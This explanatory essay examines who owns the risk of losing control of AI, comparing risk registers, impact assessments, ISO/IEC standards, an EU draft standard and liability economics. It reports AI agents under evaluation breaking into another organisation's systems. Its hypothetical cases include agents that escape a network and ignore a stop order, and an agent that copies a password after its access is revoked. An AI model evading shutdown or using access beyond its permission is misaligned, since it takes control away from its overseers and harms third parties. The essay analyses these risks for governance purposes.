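# Loss of Control of AI: Organisational Risk, Societal Impact and Who Owns the Danger

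## Risk registers, impact assessments and loss of control

Loss of control of AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. It has become more practical with the spread of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of them run on large language models.

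AI developers already record dangers to the company in a risk register and dangers to other people in an impact assessment. Loss of control could ruin a developer, but in the serious scenarios most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. It is not obvious which document such a danger belongs in, or who is then responsible for preventing it. The answer depends on management standards (published requirements for how an organisation runs its processes), developers' own safety policies, and the law.

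### Two documents about one product

A risk register is an organisation's running list of its risks, with a rating, a response and a named owner for each. Registers are common in fields such as cybersecurity, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies sometimes keep one to satisfy a regulator. Managers typically write the entries for their own departments. Executives, the board and auditors read them, but outsiders rarely do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys where established risk management fails to fit the most capable AI systems. It argues that a good register also records the assumptions behind the entries, the method used to identify each risk, and the changes from one version to the next.

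An impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system may affect people and society. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) publishes guidance on carrying one out, for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It recommends assessments from the design stage through to monitoring after release, with updates as needed. Product, legal and compliance staff usually write the assessment for the managers who approve the system, sometimes for customers, and for a regulator where the law requires it.

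Many companies need both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001, the main management standard for AI, requires a risk assessment, plus a separate impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people.

A single failure can illustrate the difference. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent that books outpatient appointments, and the agent tends to give late slots to patients whose referral letters contain little detail. The product and all the figures below are invented.

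| | Entry in the risk register | Entry in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hospitals discover unfair booking and complain | Patients with thin referral letters wait longer |
| Consequence | Loss of two contracts, a fine, bad press: up to £3 million | Some patients get a diagnosis weeks late; people without a regular doctor fare worst |
| Rating | Likelihood medium, effect high | Severe and hard to reverse, for about 1 patient in 200 |
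| Response | Monthly check of waiting times; a contract clause that caps the company's liability | A clerk reviews thin letters; patients can ask for a human decision |
| Name on the entry | Head of product, as risk owner | The author, and the manager who approves the study |

Both entries describe the same fault accurately. The liability cap improves the first entry but does not shorten any patient's wait. Ziosi and colleagues do not count such responses as risk mitigation, because transferring or accepting a risk does not itself reduce harm. The patients here are third parties, neither the developer nor its customer, and the register measures the harm to them by what the company expects to pay for it.

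The last row also matters. A risk owner is the person or body that is accountable for a risk and has the authority to manage it. The head of product can probably change the booking agent, but the author of the impact assessment may have no power to change anything.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly than the plain definition above. In its scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording also covers cases where a path exists but nobody would want to take it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it restricts the term to catastrophic cases, and bases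 its emergency response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. According to that paper, even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, and some would leave humanity permanently marginalised instead.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term more broadly. The panel, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, applies it wherever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, including failures that people later end. This broader definition is more useful for deciding who owns the risk. It covers the period before a catastrophe, which is most of the time an owner has to act, and a company can log a recoverable failure, study it and give somebody the job of preventing the next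 one.

Some forms of loss of control would be sudden and others gradual. The 2026 report does not sort them by speed, though it notes that the scenarios differ in how quickly they develop. Its own division is by cause:

- Active loss of control means that AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by disabling monitoring or evading shutdown.
- Passive loss of control means that people give control away, by relying on AI for decisions until they can no longer exercise real oversight.

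Passive loss of control is gradual almost by nature, while active loss of control could happen within hours or take much longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Speed affects who can own the risk, because the owner needs the authority to act the same day if a failure is sudden, and has to keep monitoring for years without a notable incident if it is gradual.

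The 2026 report lists three conditions for an active scenario. The system must have the capability to undermine control. It must also have a propensity to use that capability, often because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers, users or society intend. Finally, people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage. A developer has considerable influence over all three conditions, which is one reason to think the risk should have an owner.

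### How far experts disagree about the likelihood

According to the 2025 report, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still describes opinion as varying greatly, and attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

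A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known individuals, which run from 10–20% for the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that many of these people give no time frame and that they define catastrophe differently. None of these figures is an estimate of loss of control as such, because a system could escape control and do limited damage, which the survey question would not count.

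The evidence also changed during 2026. In February, according to the report, current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. By September the UN panel was responding to a real case, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in its press release that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the year's incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control.

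Others on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were uneasy with the tone. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes one member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The panel's summary of its findings, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for severe loss of control.

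The February judgement therefore looks dated for the wider sense of "loss of control", while the severe sense remains contested. Organisations can decide who owns the risk without settling that disagreement. Companies routinely list improbable risks in their registers when the effect would be large enough, and a 5% chance of a disaster on this scale would be alarming in any register.

### The argument that nobody owns the risk

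The suspicion that loss of control falls between the two documents can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. A risk register counts harm to other people only as far as that harm threatens the company.
2. An impact assessment covers a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, so it misses a system that acts against everyone's intentions.
3. No other instrument gives the risk to someone able to reduce it.

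The conclusion is that nobody owns the risk of loss of control. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, since none of the works below combines its three premises. Each premise has support in published work, but the published claim is always weaker than the premise.

The way risk managers define risk supports the claim about registers. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the general standard for organisations, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with a safety standard that defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ISO's focus on an organisation's objectives and the EU AI Act's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. Ziosi and colleagues also describe risk bearing capacity, a technique that limits acceptable risk to what an organisation can take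 without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. Under this technique, harm to outsiders counts when it affects the organisation, for example through a lawsuit or a lost customer.

However, these definitions allow a company to make public safety one of its objectives, and then harm to the public counts directly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), an early attempt to bring catastrophic risk into AI standards, covered damage to society and damage to an organisation's mission and reputation in the same scheme. The premise is therefore a claim about what companies do by default, and evidence about actual companies could disprove it.

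According to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), ISO/IEC 42001 expects an impact assessment to cover the intended use, the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the positive and negative effects on individuals and societies. Ziosi and colleagues consider this scoping hard to apply to the most capable systems. They argue that decision-makers must look beyond intended uses, that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

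Use and misuse both involve a person who wants something. For the appointments agent, the intended use is booking, and a foreseeable misuse is a clerk moving a friend up the queue. Suppose the agent copies a password so that it can keep booking after an administrator has revoked its access. Nobody used or misused the agent to do this, so an assessor who works through those two headings in good faith could miss it completely.

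Yet what is foreseeable changes over time. Developers and a UN panel have published accounts of agents that evade restrictions, so a careful assessor can hardly call such behaviour unforeseeable now, though that may have been more reasonable in 2024. The assessor could record it among the negative effects, regardless of who, if anyone, intended it. ISO's advice to update assessments throughout a system's life supports adding it.

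The claim that no other instrument fills the gap is the most ambitious, because a single counterexample would disprove it. The sources document particular gaps, but this does not prove that nothing fills them. The 2026 report finds no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI supply chains blur the roles of provider, producer and user, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom, which weakens accountability further down the chain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 records that the UK had no AI-specific legislation, and that the research organisation RAND had urged governments to consider making it mandatory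 to report loss of control incidents.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think corporate liability is already a good instrument for dealing with the risk. They object to the language of loss of control. In their view, a developer should expect harmful shortcuts if it gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak. They think describing the result as a misbehaving model takes the blame off the company. On this account, the developer is the obvious owner of the risk and can be held to account without first settling the odds of catastrophe.

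The panel's brief, as they quote it, accepts that civil liability can place some of the costs on those responsible. But it notes that causation can be difficult to prove, reasonable care difficult to define, and losses too large for a single firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues are right that people still chose the goal and the safeguards, even if the failure is called "misalignment". Still, liability mainly settles who pays afterwards. It gives the danger an owner in the full sense only if the prospect of paying leads someone with authority to reduce the danger beforehand, which is much less certain when the possible loss exceeds the company's assets.

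The three premises are not equally important to the argument. If impact assessments covered loss of control very well, companies would know more about the danger, but the risk could still lack an owner, because assessing a risk does not give anyone the power to stop a system. The premise about registers has a different weakness. Even a narrow register can contain a line such as "agent damages another firm's systems, which then sues", with a capable manager's name beside it. That manager owns the part of the risk that would fall on the company. If the argument works, it shows that the rest of the risk, which may be nearly all of it, has no owner.

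### Two test cases

Two hypothetical cases make it possible to check the premises against particular standards, policies and laws.

**Case A.** A developer sets a group of AI agents to work on an internal task, such as raising their score on a technical test. The agents get out of the developer's network and into the computers of an organisation that has no contract with the developer. An engineer notices and tells the agents to stop, but they continue.

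This is fast, active loss of control, and the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face make it easy to imagine. There is one developer, one victim and a log of what happened, and somebody at the developer can presumably cut off the computers running the agents. But this is internal deployment, meaning that the developer is using its own system inside the company. There is no customer and perhaps no planned release, so there may have been no occasion to write an impact assessment.

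In Case B, many firms hand decisions about matters such as loans, freight or hospital staffing to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and competitors already use them. After some years, nobody can take the decisions back, because the employees who knew how to make them have left and any firm that returned to human judgement would lose its business to the others.

According to the House of Lords Library, this outcome could arise because AI decisions may be too fast or complex for meaningful oversight, people place too much trust in automated results, and competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In case B, no system disobeys its instructions. Each firm's impact assessment could be thorough and correct about the one system it covers, and each risk register could contain a sensible entry about dependence on a supplier.

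Whether case B counts as loss of control depends on whose definition applies. The 2026 report limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and covers similar matters partly under human autonomy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes passively ceding control in its definition. Under this wider definition, people who can no longer direct, correct or shut down the systems that run their lending and logistics have lost control of them, even if every system does what its buyer asked for.

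## How risk standards treat harm to the company and harm to others

Management standards are a good first test of the premises because they set out what a company should record about its AI systems and whose losses it should count. Adopting them is mostly voluntary, although EU law attaches legal benefits to some. The main standards define "risk" differently.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, the general risk standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so unexpectedly high sales are a risk just as a lawsuit is. Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write safety provisions into standards, instead defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition excludes good effects and does not mention anyone's objectives.

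Ziosi and colleagues base the structure of their review on ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content, because they think protecting human life comes first with the most capable AI systems. The EU AI Act also defines risk in terms of harm. In its 2024 slide presentation *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, the European Commission says the Act's definition matches those in Guide 51 and the EU's other product laws, which cover goods such as machinery, medical devices and toys. It contrasts the Act's definition with those based on the effect of uncertainty.

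The difference matters most when harm doesn't show up in the company's accounts. Suppose the hospital appointments agent gives a patient a late slot, the illness gets worse during the wait, and nobody connects the two. This is harm under Guide 51, and the chance of it is a risk. ISO 31000 treats it as a risk only if it affects one of the company's objectives, such as a target for waiting times. A company with purely commercial objectives would have nothing to record, because there was no complaint, fine or lost contract.

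ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more loosely than ISO 31000. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. Clause 3.7 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives". A note to clause 6.1.1 explains that definitions vary between industries and that each organisation should first adopt a view of risk that suits its context. The note gives the Guide 51 definition as an example. A developer can therefore follow the standard using either the ISO 31000 or the Guide 51 definition.

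ISO/IEC 23894, the companion guidance on managing AI risk, has the same overall structure as ISO 31000, but Ziosi and colleagues report that its list of stakeholders includes affected communities and society at large. According to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, it covers impacts on the organisation, individuals and societies within a single process. Ziosi and colleagues write that organisations using the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also map impacts at several levels, from individuals to communities and society as a whole.

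### How much risk is acceptable

Each definition suggests a different test for whether a risk is acceptable. A company that counts threats to its objectives would naturally set the limit at its own risk-bearing capacity, while the limit for harm to people is a rate of harm that does not depend on the company's finances.

Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of limits on harm. Under a 1988 figure from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have, on average, one such failure per century. Under 2020 figures from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

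The financial and safety tests can rank the same risks in opposite order. Suppose a company can absorb a loss of £500 million. One of its products has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing somebody, which would cost the company £20 million in compensation and lost sales. The company could easily absorb that loss, but the risk of death is ten times the level at which the nuclear limit makes it unacceptable. The company also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a trade secret worth £2 billion. That loss would ruin the company without injuring anyone, so the risk is grave on the financial test but falls outside the safety test.

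When a risk falls between the two nuclear figures, the usual rule is to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Even though the risk is already below the upper limit, the operator has to keep reducing it until further reductions are no longer reasonable.

Other industries use comparisons instead of fixed numbers. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. If this principle were applied to loss of control, the result would depend almost entirely on which system was used for comparison. Almost any capable agent looks dangerous compared with a chatbot from a few years ago, which could not have broken into another company's network, but the same agent may look normal compared with a rival's latest one.

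Under another principle, a risk is acceptable if the organisation reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer might argue that its agents find enough software flaws to offset the risk that some agents escape. That argument would be weak if the people who benefit from the fixes are not the people an escape would harm.

All of these limits are hard to apply to loss of control. Aviation engineers can count flight-hours and past failures, but Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. Another difference is that the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and an airline or manufacturer cannot relax it when it becomes inconvenient.

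### The steps in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no limits of this kind. It sets out a process, and the part that matters here is in clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3:

1. The company writes its own criteria for telling acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives".
3. It assesses the potential consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies" and, where applicable, a realistic likelihood.
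4. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.
5. It chooses responses, checks its safeguards against a reference list of 38 in Annex A, and justifies leaving any of them out.
6. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

Clause 6.1.4 adds the impact assessment. The company has to document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. On paper, any harm to outsiders that an assessor finds should therefore reach the people who decide how to handle risks.

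The third step is the strongest objection to the premise that harm to other people counts in a register only as far as it threatens the company. A company that analysed only its own losses would not conform to the standard. The register entry for the appointments agent, which lists lost contracts, a fine and bad press, would be incomplete unless the company had also assessed the late diagnoses somewhere in its risk analysis.

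A defender of the premise could point to the order of the steps. The company considers society when it analyses consequences, after it has already listed the risks that bear on its AI objectives. If none of those objectives concerns the safety of outsiders, the company might never list a danger to them.

Annex C makes this less likely. Several of the eleven objectives it suggests, including safety, fairness, privacy and environmental impact, concern other people. But the annex is only informative, meaning it contains no requirements, and each company decides which objectives are relevant to it. The annex also lists seven sources of risk, none of which mentions people losing control of a system. The closest are the level of automation and the unknown factors that come with immature technology.

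The order of the steps is probably not decisive, because harm to others can also enter the risk assessment through the impact assessment. The company has to consider the impact assessment's results whether or not they relate to an objective. If the assessor writes that an agent could damage strangers' computers, the people responsible for the risk assessment cannot properly claim that the danger was outside their remit.

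The way risks are accepted is a more serious weakness. The standard requires the company to assess harm to others but does not set how much weight that harm gets. The company writes the criteria, and its managers accept whatever risk is left. A manager could read an accurate description of a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for strangers and approve it under the company's own criteria. An auditor checking conformity with the process might find nothing to object to. The strangers take no part in the decision and may never hear about it, since the company also decides which interested parties see the impact assessment.

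ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess harm to others, so the premise about registers is false for this standard. But once the company has assessed that harm, it may give it as much or as little weight as it likes. For loss of control this is nearly as worrying, because most of the harm in a serious case would fall on others. Listing more victims in the register would not solve the problem unless somebody also constrained the criteria a company uses to weigh the harm.

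### What an impact assessment has to cover

The premise about impact assessments is a fair paraphrase, but only of the part of clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 that refers to "intended use and foreseeable misuse". The same sentence also covers the consequences of deploying a system, and the sentence before it covers the consequences of developing, providing or using AI. Any damage from the appointments agent that copies a password is a consequence of deploying it, so it belongs in the assessment.

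Annex B.5 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, which gives guidance on carrying out the assessment, is more explicit. It suggests documenting "predictable failures, their potential impacts and measures taken to mitigate them", as well as the tools people have for overseeing the system. It recommends looking at effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being and human rights. Its examples of societal impact range from taxes to national security.

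However, loss of control is hard to recognise in these examples. Most of the harms the annex describes, such as deepfakes, election interference and unfair refusals of credit, involve a person misusing the system or a system reproducing old biases. Its closest example to a dangerous machine is a malfunctioning self-driving car. A company can also leave out parts of the guidance in Annex B without justifying the omission.

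ISO/IEC 42005 gives the more detailed guidance on impact assessments, in the form of recommendations. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), adapts its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from Guide 51. The term covers use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A note lists children, elderly people and people with disabilities as examples of users whose behaviour an assessor should consider.

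The draft also allows an information system to be an intended user. One AI agent that calls on another could therefore count as a user, and the assessor would have to predict what it might do. This is helpful for groups of agents, although the drafters probably did not intend it, since the note on predictable behaviour covers only humans. An agent that breaks out without a user being involved still does not fit the definition of misuse.

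ISO/IEC 42005 treats failures separately from misuse. The published text, in BSI's British edition, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has a clause headed "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse". The draft's sample template has one entry for the impact of failure and another for the impact of misuse. An assessor who fills in both has to consider what happens when the system goes wrong by itself, contrary to the premise that impact assessments omit this.

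An assessor might still not think of an escape as a failure. In case A, the agents leave the developer's network while trying to raise their score on a test, and they might well raise it, so the system is working if judged by the task alone. "Failure" usually suggests a machine that does too little or gives the wrong answer, but loss of control can come from a machine that pursues its task too resourcefully. Neither standard has a heading that would prompt the assessor to ask whether people could lose control of the system.

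The drafters also had to decide how speculative an assessment should be. The marked-up draft contains two versions of one heading, "Actual and potential impacts" and "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", and the published standard uses the second. Although this makes little difference for most products, it gives assessors a reason to leave out rare catastrophes that are possible but have never happened. That reason no longer applies to agents escaping, because this has already happened.

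The standards differ on whether an impact assessment must lead to action. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a process by which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts on people. In ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation only has to consider them. techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* makes a similar distinction, in which an impact assessment identifies foreseeable impacts and a risk assessment sets strategies for mitigation. If companies divide the work this way, an impact assessment can describe loss of control well, but any action will depend on the risk assessment, which applies the company's own criteria for acceptable risk.

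Both standards, as worded, give a careful assessor a place to record a system acting against everyone's intentions, so the premise that an impact assessment misses such behaviour is false. The wording does not show whether assessors at companies actually record it.

### Case A under ISO/IEC 42001

Suppose that the developer in case A, whose agents escape into another organisation's computers, had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 beforehand.

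The developer would first have had to decide whether the standard covered the project. Under clause 4.3, a company sets the boundary of its own management system. The developer could have included its commercial products and left out its research computers, as long as it documented the boundary. The standard would then have done nothing to prevent case A, and the developer could still truthfully have said that it conformed.

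If the research computers were inside the boundary, the danger would be easy to identify, because Annex C suggests security as an objective and agents that leave the network obviously threaten it. Analysing the consequences would be less straightforward, because the central clause, 6.1.2, strangely omits the most obvious victim. It covers consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies", but the victim in case A is a different organisation, so on a literal reading it is none of these. A sensible analyst would include it anyway, perhaps through the effects on its staff and customers. The standard's definition of an interested party does cover any organisation that an activity can affect.

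The developer should also have carried out an impact assessment, even with no customer and no planned release, because clause 6.1.4 covers developing AI as well as using it. However, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 allows a company to assess only the systems it considers high-risk, if it documents what "high-risk" means, so an internal test could easily avoid a full assessment. The draft also lists the company's risk appetite among the factors that can shape the assessment process. But it recommends considering a single assessment for interconnected AI systems, which would suit a group of agents better than assessing each one alone.

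The developer would have had to devise most of its safeguards itself. None of the 38 reference controls in Annex A mentions containing a system or shutting it down. The controls on monitoring and event logs might have helped the engineer notice the escape sooner, but they would not have made the agents obey. Clause 6.1.3 requires a company to work out whether it needs controls beyond those in the annex, and this company plainly did. A designated manager would then have accepted the remaining risk, partly on behalf of an organisation that did not know about the project.

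The standard is more useful once something has gone wrong. If the incident is a departure from the standard's requirements or from the company's own, clause 10.2 requires the company to control the problem, deal with its consequences, look for the cause and check whether something similar could happen elsewhere. There are gaps here too:

- Annex A includes a plan for communicating incidents to users of the system. The users in case A are the developer's own staff. For other interested parties, the developer only has to determine what its reporting obligations are, so the standard itself does not oblige it to warn the victim.
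- A company must repeat its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but must repeat its impact assessment only at planned intervals or when somebody proposes a significant change. Nobody proposes that agents should start ignoring instructions. The developer would have to reassess the risk promptly, while the study of harm to people could wait for its next scheduled date.

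A conscientious developer would have gone into case A with the danger on its list, a plan for dealing with it and a manager who had approved the plan. That is considerably more than one would expect from the argument that nobody owns the risk. But much of this depends on the developer being conscientious, because the developer sets the boundary, the criteria and the definition of risk.

### The European objection and the draft standard

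European officials have criticised the ISO approach for some time. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that managing risks to those objectives is fundamentally different from addressing the risks AI systems pose to individuals. It calls for standards that examine the product as well as the company behind it. It says ISO/IEC 42001 has some usable clauses but is "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act".

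The European Commission's presentation makes more specific complaints about ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, including their definition of risk, their limited attention to products, and their reliance on guidance rather than firm requirements. Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 partly answers this criticism by requiring companies to analyse consequences for individuals and societies. But a product safety law requires a company to reduce harm to people, while a company can comply with ISO/IEC 42001 even if it studies the harm and decides to accept it.

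The EU's alternative is a set of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. The standard on risk is *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228 from CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies.

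The May 2026 draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to its scope. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it defines risk by harm, as Guide 51 does. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect people in one of those ways. In case A, a break-in that exposed private data would probably count, while one that only wasted the victim's computing time might not.

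The draft also takes its definition of misuse from the AI Act, which is broader than the one in ISO/IEC 42005. Foreseeable misuse can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". An assessor would therefore have good reason to examine how agents might influence one another, without having to argue that an agent is a kind of user.

The two approaches also differ in which responses to risk they accept. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company choose how to treat a risk. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets an order of preference, described in the Commission's presentation. The provider should first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, then add safeguards against what it cannot eliminate, and finally give users the information and training they need. The liability cap in the appointments company's register would not count as any of these.

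However, the European draft is less strict about acceptable risk than the aviation and nuclear rules. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, including the overall risk that remains after all the safeguards, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". No outside body has fixed a maximum probability of harm to people, so the provider still chooses the number. Requiring the provider to choose one is an improvement, and the provider must also take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account.

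The draft has no legal force yet, and its text can still change in response to comments. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing from Germany's standards institute, DIN, shows that the German public enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Even after the standard is published, the European Commission has to check it against the AI Act before companies that follow it can be presumed to comply.

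The larger limitation is that the draft was never meant for the developers of the most capable models. The JRC brief explains that the Commission's request for standards covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes recruitment tools and some medical devices, but not the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The request would cover a company that builds a recruitment tool on top of a large language model, but generally not the developer that runs the same model as an agent on its own computers, as in case A. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice instead.

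ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore the main risk management standard available to frontier developers, and they can decide whether "risk" means harm to people or a threat to the company's own plans.

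## How much of a catastrophe the developer itself would pay for

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer decides for itself how heavily to weigh harm to strangers against its own plans. Economic theory predicts that a company that cares only about money would count that harm only up to the amount it could itself lose, because nobody can collect more from a bankrupt company than it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

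Lawyers call people or companies judgment-proof when they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), examines how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

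For a company that cares only about its average gains and losses, the argument can be put in a simple formula. Let H be the harm an accident would do, A the company's assets, c its yearly spending on safety, and p(c) the yearly probability of the accident, which falls as spending rises. The best level of spending for society as a whole minimises

c + p(c) × H

while the company minimises

c + p(c) × min(H, A)

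where min(H, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the company could pay for all the harm, the formulas are the same. Once H exceeds A, further harm makes no difference to the company's choice.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's AI system causes $1 trillion of harm, and the developer has $50 billion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, of which the developer would bear $0.5 billion, or 5%. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and halved the probability would save society $5 billion a year on average, but it would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer guided by money alone would turn it down.

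How much the developer spends depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Suppose the yearly probability is 1% divided by (1 + c), where c is yearly spending in billions of dollars, so spending $1 billion halves the risk and spending $2 billion cuts it to a third. The best amount for society is $2.16 billion a year, which reduces the probability to 0.32%. The developer with $50 billion to lose would spend nothing, and would start spending only if it had more than $100 billion to lose.

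How much a developer pays also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table assumes that courts require companies to spend $2.16 billion on care, the amount that is best for society, and shows the resulting probability of disaster in brackets.

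| Developer's assets | Yearly safety spending under strict liability | Yearly safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | None (1%) | None (1%) |
| $131 billion | $0.14 billion (0.87%) | $0.14 billion (0.87%) |
| $300 billion | $0.73 billion (0.58%) | $2.16 billion (0.32%) |
| $1 trillion | $2.16 billion (0.32%) | $2.16 billion (0.32%) |

A negligence rule works better in the third row because a careful company escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. In this example, negligence produces the right amount of care from any developer with more than $250 billion, a quarter of the possible harm. Shavell proved the general result that negligence can lead to full care even when a company could not pay for all the harm. That result depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is hard when developers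 themselves disagree about how to keep AI agents under control.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so accident victims might have to compete with suppliers for whatever money was left.

A company can lose more than its cash, though. Its owners would also lose the future profits they expect, which make up most of a young technology company's value. If investors valued a developer at $1 trillion, its owners would have that much at stake, and their interests would match society's in the worked example. This is a good reason not to treat the 5% as an estimate for any real developer. But a high valuation does less to align the owners' interests with society's as the disaster gets bigger,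 because no company is worth a meaningful fraction of the harm in the most severe loss of control scenarios.

The problem does not arise for smaller accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) examines whether the leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. A developer with $131 billion could pay that without insurance. The damage would probably be far smaller still in case A, where agents break into one other organisation's computers. Even a selfish developer would have reason to take all of that damage into account, if the victim found out and sued.

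Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build something at all. In the worked example, a project that earned $2 billion a year after costs would be attractive to the developer, even though it imposed an expected $10 billion of harm on everyone else. Safety rules cannot fully correct this because, as Shavell points out, a company that obeys them does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

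### Reputation and personal danger

A developer that causes a disaster may lose customers and staff even if nobody sues. This gives it another reason to be careful, but it does not raise the limit on how much the company can lose, because a company's reputation is valuable only for the business it brings in. An accident large enough to bankrupt the company would already destroy that value, so protecting its reputation gives the company no extra reason to prevent an accident ten times worse.

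A developer's reputation also depends partly on how other developers behave. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If this is right, careful developers bear part of the reputational damage from a careless rival's accidents.

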